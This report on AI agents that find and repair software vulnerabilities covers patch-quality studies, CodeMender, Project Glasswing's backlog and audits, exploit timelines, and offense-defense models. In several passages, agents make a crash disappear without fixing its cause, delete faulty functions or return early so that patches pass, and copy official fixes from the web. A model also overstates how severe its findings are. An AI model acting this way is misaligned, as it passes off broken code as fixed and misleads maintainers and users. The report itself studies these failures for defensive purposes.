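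- **Hiding the crash.** Some flaws made a program loop forever. Instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop, agents added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The program stopped hanging, but the faulty logic was still there.
- **Fixing one path only.** In libexif, the library for photo metadata, a memory-handling function left behind a pointer to memory that was no longer in use. Agents repaired the place that had called the function, so any other code that called it was still at risk.
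- **Changing behavior.** A patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave pixels along the edges the wrong colors. The project's tests didn't cover this.
- **Adding a new flaw.** A patch for systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, removed an instruction that released memory. The program then lost a little memory each time that code ran.

Enlarging the buffer in the OPEN program is one of the patches that hide the crash. A less obvious mistake would be to add the right length check but return from the function early without freeing the memory that held the message. An attacker could then send overlong messages until the server ran out of memory.

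The more accurate contest systems did better than the laboratory agents. About 16 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 percent of Trail of Bits's were wrong. Zhang and colleagues point to three additional checks that accurate systems tended to use. Some systems tested each patch against several proofs of the same flaw, so a 300-letter message would have shown that enlarging the buffer did not fix the flaw. Some briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for inputs that still broke it. Others asked a language model whether the patch fixed the cause or only the symptom.

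None of the teams switched these checks off to measure their effect, so the evidence for them is only a correlation. The comparison with the laboratory is also uneven, because the contest systems could submit patches only for flaws they had found and could hold back doubtful ones, whereas the laboratory agents had to try to patch all 63 flaws. Shellphish, whose system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, submitted no wrong patches, but Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched explain much of this.

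PatchIsland's results show why the definition of success matters. In a later test, it produced plausible patches for 84 of 92 contest flaws, or 91 percent. In the contest itself, the organizers examined patches by hand and confirmed 31 of the 42 that PatchIsland submitted, or 74 percent. (Zhang and colleagues report 84 percent for the same system, which fits 31 out of 37, so they probably excluded some submissions.) During development, the team noticed that some of its agents were fast because they deleted the faulty function or returned from it early. The system accepted the first plausible patch it received, so the team had to schedule its more careful agents first.

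People also write faulty patches. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found about 12 percent of security patches defective. Seven percent did not fully fix the flaw, and 5 percent introduced another. The total is lower than the best contest teams' error rates, but the definitions differ, and the study's figure excludes patches that merely changed a program's behavior.

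### Results with stronger models

Newer models write better patches. In early 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the laboratory test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of agent and model. The best combination fixed about 45 flaws, compared with Claude Code's 33 a year earlier. About 20 percent of its plausible patches were wrong. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

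Two later studies replaced expert reading with stricter automatic tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used the tests that developers had added when they originally fixed each flaw. One flaw was in a function of the programming language PHP that lists the numbers between two values. The function crashed when given a number and an empty list. An obvious patch is to reject any pair that isn't two pieces of text, but PHP is supposed to accept a number paired with text such as "0". That patch passes PHP's existing tests but fails the developers' new one.

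In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) generated more inputs for each flaw with about 20 minutes of fuzzing. A patch had to stop every input from triggering the flaw. On harmless inputs, the patched program had to give the same output as a version the researchers had repaired by hand.

| Test | Flaws | Strongest setup | Passed basic checks | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
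| Zhang and colleagues | 63 from the contest | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 52% (expert reading) |
| Team Atlanta | The same 63 | Best of ten setups, February 2026 | About 89% | About 71% (expert reading) |
| Le and colleagues | 112 past flaws | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% (developers' tests) |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 past flaws in altered code | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% (more inputs, outputs and tests) |

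In the last two studies, the basic check is only whether the patch stops the original crash. The lower scores in the last column don't mean that newer models are worse, because the tasks differ. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions in the crash report. Le and colleagues' test may also reject a sound patch if the developers handled an unusual input differently.

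In Shen and colleagues' study, half of the GPT-5.6 Sol patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stricter tests had added a narrow check near where the program crashed. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the share of flaws solved only from 59 to 61.5 percent. About 7 percent of the patches that passed the stricter tests still left part of the cause in place.

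Some of the agents' apparent skill on older tests may also come from memorized fixes. On an earlier set of well-known flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. Some similarity is expected, because there are few ways to write a simple fix such as a length check. To make recall less useful, the researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. Le and colleagues also found agents looking up the official fix on the web or in the project's history when nothing prevented it.

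Researchers disagree about whether the model or the software around it matters more. Xu and colleagues tested four systems on 19 Java flaws, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code produced 16 plausible patches, a single agent 13, a fixed sequence of steps 10 and a team of specialized agents 8. Team Atlanta found that changing the model usually made more difference than changing the agent. Both findings can be right, because Team Atlanta compared only general-purpose coding agents, which work in similar ways. Shen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the same GPT-5.6 Sol model, Codex solved 59 percent of their tasks, Team Atlanta's contest system 48 percent, Trail of Bits's 43 percent and Theori's 30 percent. Trail of Bits's system failed to find the relevant code in nearly a quarter of the tasks, and Theori's could end a run before it had a working patch. Shen and colleagues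 attribute part of the shortfall of Team Atlanta's system to fixed steps that its designers had built in to make up for weaker models.

Running several agents can still help, because a sound patch is easier to recognize beside one that only blocks the crash. When Team Atlanta asked a model to choose among plausible patches from three different agents, the choice was usually at least as good as the best single agent's patch. Adding more agents brought no reliable gain.

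Automatic checks are also too coarse to compare good systems. Kumushi and Codex scored about the same when Wang and colleagues replayed the proof, ran the project's tests and tried more crashing inputs. Experts then compared 144 pairs of patches without knowing which system had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 pairs and Codex's in 39, and saw no difference in 37.

### CodeMender

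CodeMender is Google DeepMind's agent for repairing software. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that open-source projects accepted 72 of its security fixes in its first six months, some in projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. In one case, the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but the real mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in an XML document. CodeMender used a debugger and a code search tool to find the mistake.

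Besides running tests and fuzzing, CodeMender compares how the old and new versions of the code behave. A separate language model checks the differences for unintended changes, and the agent revises the patch if the model finds any. This comparison is meant to catch patches that change a program's behavior, the most common kind of error in Team Atlanta's test. When CodeMender was announced, human researchers still reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

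Since July 2026, Google has attached CodeMender's patches to OSS-Fuzz reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram write that Google's engineers review the patches during the trial, and that the service sends none to projects that forbid AI-written code. The 72 accepted fixes show that the system can produce useful patches, but its error rate is not publicly known because Google has not published how many patches its reviewers or the projects rejected.

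### Removing whole classes of flaws

A patch removes one flaw, but some changes can protect a program against every mistake of the same kind. Popa and Flynn describe using CodeMender to add notes to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. The notes give the compiler the length of each buffer, and the compiler inserts a length check wherever the program uses the buffer. With such a check, an overlong message would stop the OPEN program instead of overwriting neighboring memory.

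Attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the victim clicking on anything. According to Popa and Flynn, the notes would have made that flaw and most other overflows in the annotated code impossible to exploit. But an attacker might still be able to crash the program, and the notes don't protect the parts of the library that lack them.

A more thorough approach is to translate the program from C into a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out most memory errors when the program compiles and checks for the rest as it runs. But C code leaves out information that Rust needs, such as how long a buffer is and which part of the program should release it. A line-by-line translator can avoid this problem by marking the code "unsafe", which lets it use raw memory addresses without these checks, but then the original flaw may survive. A better translation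 reorganizes the code, and someone then has to show that the whole new program behaves like the old one, just as they would for the smaller change made by a patch.

Translation also leaves many flaws in place. Java is already memory-safe, yet 23 of the 63 contest flaws were in Java programs. These flaws included endless loops and file paths that let an attacker reach forbidden files.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise description of what the program should do. For the OPEN program, the specification might be that the copy never writes outside the buffer. A proof would cover messages of every length, whereas fuzzing covers only the messages it tries. The patch that enlarges the buffer would fail verification because a 300-letter message could still overflow it.

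A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification requires only that the program never write outside its buffer, a useless program that rejects every message would meet it. The specification must also describe which messages the program should accept and what it should do with them. Most existing software has no such description, and a language model that writes one from the code may copy the programmer's mistake into it. The proof also relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and any unverified libraries, and developers may have to repair it whenever they change the program. Verification is therefore easiest to justify for small, stable pieces of code that many other programs depend on.

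## From a reported flaw to a protected computer

A proof of vulnerability or a verified patch protects nobody until several people have acted on it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Daniel Stenberg (2025), who leads the curl project, described the maintainers' share of this work before the large AI scans began. Seven experienced maintainers handled three or four private reports a week, and one of them usually replied within an hour. Several people then took hours to days to decide whether a report was right, and most reports were dismissed. For the few real vulnerabilities, the maintainers worked out with the reporter what triggered the flaw and how serious it was, and drafted a patch. They still had to release the fix, and every user had to install it.

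Before Anthropic reports a flaw in someone else's software, it or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists.

If only the search for flaws gets faster, reports pile up. Suppose a tool sends a project's maintainers 20 reports a week, which is as many as they can handle. If a better tool sends 100 a week, 800 reports will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new one will wait another 40 weeks if the maintainers take them in order. They still fix no more than 20 flaws a week, and an attacker with a similar tool could find any of the unfixed ones in the meantime.

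### Project Glasswing

Anthropic ran into this problem within weeks of launching Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The program gave Claude Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. The partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received credits to use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Anthropic's existing terms excluded companies based in or controlled from China or Russia. Independent researchers who hunt for bugs for bounties did not get the model either.

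On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It later offered the abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, through a code-scanning product, and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

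In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had 23,019 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that may not have been checked. By November 2 it had 37,966, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Over the same period, the number reported to maintainers rose from 1,596 to 5,087, so Anthropic was adding about four candidates for every report it sent. It calls human review the rate-limiting step, and six outside firms do most of that review. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace Anthropic was then keeping.

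A queue does less harm if the worst flaws are handled first, but the model's severity ratings are too high to sort it well. Of the first 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, outside reviewers confirmed that only 62 percent were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

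The maintainers were also short of time. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to the company's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include fixed flaws, and maintainers had by then fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, and Mozilla put fixes for 271 flaws into one version of Firefox. Mosk found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although they were disclosing more than twice as many. These companies have paid staff who know the code and can release an update themselves, whereas many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

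Anthropic also sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them, and had sent 1,129 by May 22. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service for established open-source projects that want such reports regularly. It scans each project and sends the maintainers whatever the model finds. In the terms in *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers get reports sooner this way, but they have to check the findings themselves.

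### The VulnCheck audit

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing's results since April. His November audit, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), uses the public ledger in which Anthropic lists the findings it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), a news article on the audit, gives a fuller breakdown but mixes up the totals behind its percentages. For example, it describes 4,866 as almost 13 percent of 5,276, when the correct share is 92 percent.

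| Findings on November 2, 2026 | Number | Share of all candidates | Share of unique, active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 100% | |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% | |
| Unique, active entries (without 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals) | 5,276 | 13.9% | 100% |
| Reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

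The 0.6 percent figure is a poor measure of how maintainers are doing, because nobody had told them about most of the candidates. The 4.1 percent figure is fairer, but probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, or 12 percent of those reported. Between Garrity's September and November audits, the dashboard's count rose by 208, while the ledger's rose by 15. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that it keeps most details of a finding out of the ledger until the disclosure period ends, so a recently fixed flaw may still appear there as reported but not patched.

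A public ledger also misses fixes that some maintainers make without publishing an advisory, which Anthropic then has to search for. It leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products as well.

Even the higher count, 629 patches, is low. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22. By November all of them were more than five months old, well past the usual 90 days for a fix. If all 629 patches had been for flaws in those reports, maintainers would have fixed about 39 percent of them. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must have been for later reports, though it could be somewhat higher if some of the early reports were duplicates.

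Most of the 5,276 entries have not been validated, although Poireault describes them as validated. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check. The firms that checked findings confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 they reviewed, but VulnCheck doubts this rate because the ledger contains so many duplicates and withdrawals. However, the rate measures only whether a bug is real, and Anthropic deliberately counts real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers choose not to fix.

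VulnCheck also takes the jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but this seems to be a misreading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and explains that the company had recently discovered many of these among the reports it had already sent. The jump therefore shows that Anthropic did not remove duplicates well enough before writing to maintainers. Garrity's September audit is better evidence for VulnCheck's worry, because it identified 18 flaws that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

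### curl and radare2

Two projects that asked for OSS Scanner's unreviewed reports have described what arrived. curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on November 5, about three months' worth at the 2025 rate. Anthropic had rated one of them medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts: five were vulnerabilities of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. In that last case the patch Anthropic proposed would have created the very flaw the report warned about. (VulnCheck and Poireault cite an earlier count, in which the maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports as vulnerabilities and confirmed six.)

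radare2, a program for taking apart and studying other programs, has more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby under the name pancake. OSS Scanner produced 372 reports, each with an input that reproduced the problem. pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, reports testing them and finding no false positives, even though the project had already fixed the bugs that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year.

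| | curl | radare2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 45 | 372 |
| Reports of real bugs | 41 | All, as far as the maintainer could tell |
| Vulnerabilities | 5, all of low severity | No separate count |
| People | A team of maintainers | One main maintainer |
| Progress | 11 bugs still open after 13 days | About 200 fixed in four days |

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Pancake's test was whether the bug was real, and by that test 91 percent of curl's reports were right too. Stenberg also asked whether an attacker could do anything worthwhile with the bug, and curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Because people use radare2 to examine files they do not trust, a crash caused by a file is more plausibly a security problem there than in curl.

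Both maintainers found that the proposed patches often needed reworking. pancake complained that they treated the symptom, missed design decisions and left similar bugs nearby. Experts who reviewed the AI Cyber Challenge flaws found the same problems. pancake's employer allowed two weeks of paid time for the repairs, which few volunteers can get from an employer. pancake also used three coding agents. When pancake had them search for similar mistakes elsewhere, the 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a redesign.

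Stenberg is considering leaving the program if the findings stay so trivial. But he points out that other people with capable models would probably have found and reported the same bugs if curl had not asked for the scan.

### Exploits from fixes and rumors

Private disclosure assumes that few people can find a flaw before the maintainers announce it. Claude's four-hour exploit for FreeBSD showed how little time remains after the announcement. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains the web server library cohttp, had reason to think that attackers could start even earlier. Madhavapeddy had received a private report that someone could use a specially written web address to reach files outside the folder a server was meant to share.

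In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes giving an agent only a rough idea of where the problem lay. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, the agent found several related flaws and built a working exploit in less than a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly so that others could review it, and about ten minutes later strangers were trying the same kind of address on his web server. He released the new version eight days after posting the fix.

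Automated scanners try addresses like these on web servers all the time, so the ten-minute interval could be a coincidence. The agent's exploit shows more directly that someone who learns the general subject of a private report may not need the report itself to exploit the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who concludes that open-source projects need new procedures for handling flaws.

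One remedy is to write and test the fix in private and publish it only with the finished release, although then fewer people can check it. Since October 26, curl has instead required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the maintainers were close to their limit and that outsiders could now help. Attackers can read these reports too, so the policy is sensible only if the maintainers are usually right about which flaws are minor.

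Projects that support several versions at once may fix a flaw in the code for the next version but neglect to copy the fix into the versions people are using. The security researcher Roi Nisimi calls these omissions backport gaps. They used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, according to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). An attacker who finds one has a published description of a flaw that no user can yet patch.

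### How long installation takes

Most of the figures above stop at the release of a patch. Anthropic notes that its count of patched flaws does not show whether anyone has installed the fixes, and Mosk gives the same warning about vendors' records. Mosk also cites a study of zero-days in which the median time a flaw stayed unpatched after somebody detected an attack was 9 days, while the mean was 34. The mean is much higher because a minority of flaws stay open for a very long time.

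Even vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit typically take three months to patch, according to findings by the credit rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. By contrast, several groups of attackers were using the BeyondTrust flaw within a week of its disclosure. Finding flaws faster does not shorten the patching delay and may make it worse, because operators have to test and schedule every extra patch.

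Anthropic advises developers to make updates easier to install and operators to spend less time testing them. It also recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs, which offer some protection until a patch arrives.

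## Whether finding more flaws leaves attackers with fewer

When defenders find a flaw first and every operator installs the patch, attackers can no longer use it. If defenders search faster, attackers should have fewer flaws to use, as long as attackers don't speed up their own searches just as much and patches reach operators in time.

### The race for a single flaw

Suppose defenders find a given flaw at a rate of *d* per year and attackers at a rate of *a*, each by chance and independently of the other. The chance that defenders find it first is

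**d ÷ (d + a)**

and the average wait until somebody finds it is 1 ÷ (d + a) years. With d = 4 and a = 1, defenders come first 80 percent of the time, and the average wait is 73 days. If a new tool makes both sides ten times faster, defenders still come first 80 percent of the time, but the wait shrinks to about 7 days.

The flaw stays open until operators install the patch, and attackers can keep looking for it in the meantime. If installation is complete *L* years after the defenders' discovery, the chance that the flaw closes before attackers find it is

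**p = d ÷ (d + a) × e^(−aL)**

Let L be three months, about what Moody's found for exploited flaws. At the original speeds, p is 62 percent. When both sides search ten times faster, p falls to 7 percent, because attackers now need only five weeks on average to find a flaw that stays open for three months. These figures are still too favorable to the defenders, since a published patch shows attackers where to look.

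### New flaws and the steady stock

Programmers also keep adding flaws. If they add 100 a year, the number that defenders have not yet found settles at 100 ÷ d, where defenders find flaws as fast as programmers add them. With d = 4, that is 25 flaws. Attackers know a ÷ (a + d) of these, which is one in five if a = 1, so they hold five zero-days on average. If both sides find flaws ten times faster, that average falls to half a zero-day, which is a gain for defenders.

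But attackers can also use flaws whose patches operators have not installed. An average flaw is open for 1/d + L years, and attackers are unaware of it for (1 − p)/a of those years. If programmers add *f* flaws a year, the number of open flaws that attackers know about is

**f × (1/d + L − (1 − p)/a)**

| With 100 new flaws a year | Flaws open at any time | Open flaws that attackers know about |
|---|---|---|
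| Original speeds | 50 | 12.3 |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 27.5 | 18.2 |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 27.5 | 3.5 |
| Both sides search ten times faster, and installation is ten times faster | 5 | 1.2 |

When both sides search faster but fixes are still installed slowly, the number of open flaws falls by nearly half, but the number attackers can use rises by about half. The third row supports giving defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did. After the head start ends, only installing fixes faster keeps the number of usable flaws low.

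Reducing the inflow also helps, since halving f would halve every number in the table. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center points out that developers can check for common errors before releasing a system. Users never have to install a patch for a flaw that developers remove then.

### More searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. In their model, a system has N flaws, attackers find A of them at random and defenders find D. The expected number that attackers have and defenders have missed is

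**A × (N − D) ÷ N**

for values of A and D up to N. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides put in the same effort. If each side finds one, attackers have 0.9 zero-days on average. If each finds five, attackers have 2.5. If each finds nine, they have 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, they have none. At low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps attackers. At high levels, defenders have found nearly everything that attackers could find.

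The race model follows the same pattern when a search begins on old code. With 1,000 old flaws and the original speeds, the number known only to attackers climbs to 82 after 81 days, then falls as defenders catch up. At ten times those speeds, it reaches the same peak after 8 days. A sudden improvement in tools could therefore give attackers more flaws to use before it leaves them with fewer. Glasswing, like the model's example, began with a large backlog of old flaws.

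Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, so defenders can eventually find every flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the result helps only organizations that invest in defense. If only attackers search for flaws, they gain at every level of effort.

Whether defenders can ever find nearly everything depends on how quickly a search runs dry. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the number of discoveries per week as

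**R = C × t^(−α)**

where *t* is the number of weeks of searching, C is the starting rate and α measures how quickly new finds become harder. If α is above one, the total levels off. If it is below one, the search keeps producing flaws indefinitely, at least until the software really has none left. Lohn and Jackson put simple fuzzers at 2 to 4 and the people in a bug bounty program, who earn money for reporting flaws, at about 0.4.

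With α = 3 and Lohn and Jackson's estimated starting rate of 85.5 flaws a week, a fuzzer would find about 43 more flaws after the first week, no matter how long it ran. The bounty hunters start at only 6 a week, but they would find about 97 by the end of the first year and would still be finding one every two weeks after ten years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that speed is more useful for cleaning up software before release. They warn that more inventive searching could be counterproductive if it keeps finding flaws that defenders have to manage. Language model agents have found flaws that years of fuzzing missed, which suggests that their α is closer to the bounty hunters'.

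Studies of older software also give little reason to expect the supply of flaws to run out soon. *Software Security Economics* found no evidence that the rate of security fixes was falling in three projects, including the Apache web server. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) reports in an added note that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD become scarcer, but later and more slowly than first estimated. These results concern human searching, so a much more capable searcher could still exhaust the flaws in a small, stable program.

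Lohn and Jackson also modeled how many computers are open to attack after a flaw becomes public. They assumed that half of all computers get a patch within about 100 days, and combined this with data on how long people take to write exploits. In their model, when a flaw becomes public before a patch exists, the share of computers that are unpatched and exposed to a working exploit peaks at 41 percent after 55 days and is still 8.5 percent after a year.

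Instant patch writing would barely change these figures, because installation causes most of the delay, but instant exploit writing would make them much worse. According to CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of this work, the two together would leave 30 percent more computers exposed on day 100 than in 2022. Installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25 percent. (The summary also says this would cut exposure on day 100 by 400 percent, which is impossible. It probably means that exposure would otherwise be five times as high.) Claude wrote an exploit for FreeBSD in four hours, which suggests that nearly instant exploits are now realistic for some flaws.

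### How often two people find the same flaw

The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain that defenders' searches would then hardly reduce the attackers' supply of zero-days. Suppose defenders find and fix 100 flaws, 6 of which attackers would have found within a year. Attackers lose those 6, but the patches reveal the other 94, which attackers can use against the many machines that have not yet been patched.

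In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured this overlap in more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, almost all of them serious. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it before it became public. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. In OpenSSL, only 2 of 57 flaws were rediscovered. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because Google's fuzzing system had filed some reports twice.

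Previous estimates were mostly lower. Ozment found just under 8 percent for Microsoft products. The RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-days and found that other people had publicly disclosed 5.76 percent of them within a year, and less than 1 percent within 90 days. In the race model, RAND's yearly figure corresponds to a = 0.06, so a second finder would take 17 years on average to discover the same flaw. At that rate, attackers would seldom find the flaw independently during a three-month installation.

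None of these studies measures attackers' discoveries directly, because attackers don't report them. Herr and colleagues also stop counting rediscoveries once a flaw becomes public, so they miss anyone who would have found it later. Discoveries are less evenly spread over time than the race model assumes. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

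All these estimates predate language model agents, which could raise the overlap if both sides use similar models. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, greater overlap favors defenders. If each side finds five of ten flaws at random, attackers have 2.5 zero-days on average, but if both sides find the same five, attackers have none. Greater overlap would also weaken Rescorla's objection, because defenders would more often fix flaws that attackers were about to find. But defenders would then have less time to get the patches installed.

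### Companies with and without Mythos Preview

Mosk tested how faster discovery affects real attacks by comparing 13 organizations in Project Glasswing (the launch partners plus IBM) with 267 Chinese companies that could not use Anthropic's models. The study covers the six months before and after the launch. Mosk subtracts the change in the Chinese group from the change in the Glasswing group, assuming that both would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. A second comparison uses 26 large companies from outside China and stops in May 2026, because some may have gained access in June.

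| Outcome for the Glasswing group | Estimated change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | Up about 120% | Chinese companies |
| Flaws disclosed per month | Up about 40% | 26 large non-Chinese companies |
| Share that attackers exploited within one month | Down about two thirds, from 1.4% | Chinese companies |
| Share that attackers exploited within three months | Down about two thirds, from 1.9% | 26 large non-Chinese companies |
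| Number that attackers exploited within three months | No detectable change | 26 large non-Chinese companies |

Disclosures rose by about 36 flaws per company per month, and the increase was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. The companies' own security teams found about 4 of each company's published flaws per month before the launch and 32 afterward, which suggests that they were making new discoveries and not just publishing old ones. Mosk also ran a version that included Russian companies, but they added only ten flaws, so the main comparison is with China.

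The 120 percent figure probably overstates what Mythos Preview added, because Chinese companies also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before the launch. When Mosk allowed for this, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 60 percent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that the model finds flaws better than its rivals. Mosk cites tests by American and British government institutes in which the model was well ahead, although these partly measured skill at writing exploits. If Schneier is right, the companies may have found more flaws because they searched harder. That would matter more for judging the model than for judging whether finding more flaws helps.

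Mosk's evidence that repairs kept pace comes partly from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. Its records rule out a slowdown in repairs of more than about 13 percent. But a flaw normally enters these records only once the vendor has fixed it. The estimated increase is about 470 disclosures a month across the group, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in about a month. Most of those 10,000 were still unpublished, so the study could miss a long queue of flaws awaiting repair.

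Outside researchers now had to compete with companies that had the model. Mosk tracked 7,237 people and teams who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing group's software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. They were just as likely to remain active. Some of the benefit may therefore have spread to software the model had not searched. But the numbers are small. Among researchers who had mostly studied the Glasswing group's code, the drop was about one flaw per person every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier trend.

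### Why the share fell but the number didn't

The share of flaws that attackers exploit could fall without any fall in attacks, so the fall alone doesn't show a gain for defense. Suppose companies publish 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6, or 1.5 percent. If companies then publish 1,200 and attackers still exploit 6, the share falls by two thirds, but attackers have as many useful flaws as before.

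Mosk calls this dilution. The Glasswing group published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. If defenders were taking flaws away from attackers, this number should eventually fall. It might not have fallen yet because attackers had probably prepared many of the exploits they used in mid-2026 before April. The estimate of the change is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40 percent.

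The constant number is still partly good news, because publishing many more flaws did not detectably increase the number that attackers used, even though public exploit code grew roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk attributes the constant number to attackers having limited capacity and choosing the most rewarding flaws. That limit would offer less protection if AI let attackers exploit many more flaws at once.

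Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, quoted by Poireault, takes a less favorable view of the low rate of exploitation, counting it among the signs that Glasswing has not lived up to its launch. On this view, attackers might never have wanted these flaws. Mosk has some evidence against this, because a standard system for predicting exploitation rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. But early ratings depend heavily on a flaw's general features, so they can't show whether attackers would have found and used it.

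VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, or 1.3 percent, which is about the rate for all flaws. If that rate holds, attackers will eventually exploit more flaws as more are discovered. However, the sample includes software from outside Glasswing, and 14 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Mosk's finding that repairs kept pace and VulnCheck's finding that maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic reported can both be right, because they cover different software and count different events. Mosk mostly studied large companies' own products and counted flaws when they became public, usually with a fix, so the count left out flaws still waiting for repair. VulnCheck studied Anthropic's reports to open-source projects and counted how many had led to a fix, which left out companies' private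 repairs. Disclosures from the Linux Foundation, the only member of Mosk's group that mainly supports open-source projects, changed little. They rose from about 9 a month to 13 after the launch and were back near 10 by the summer.

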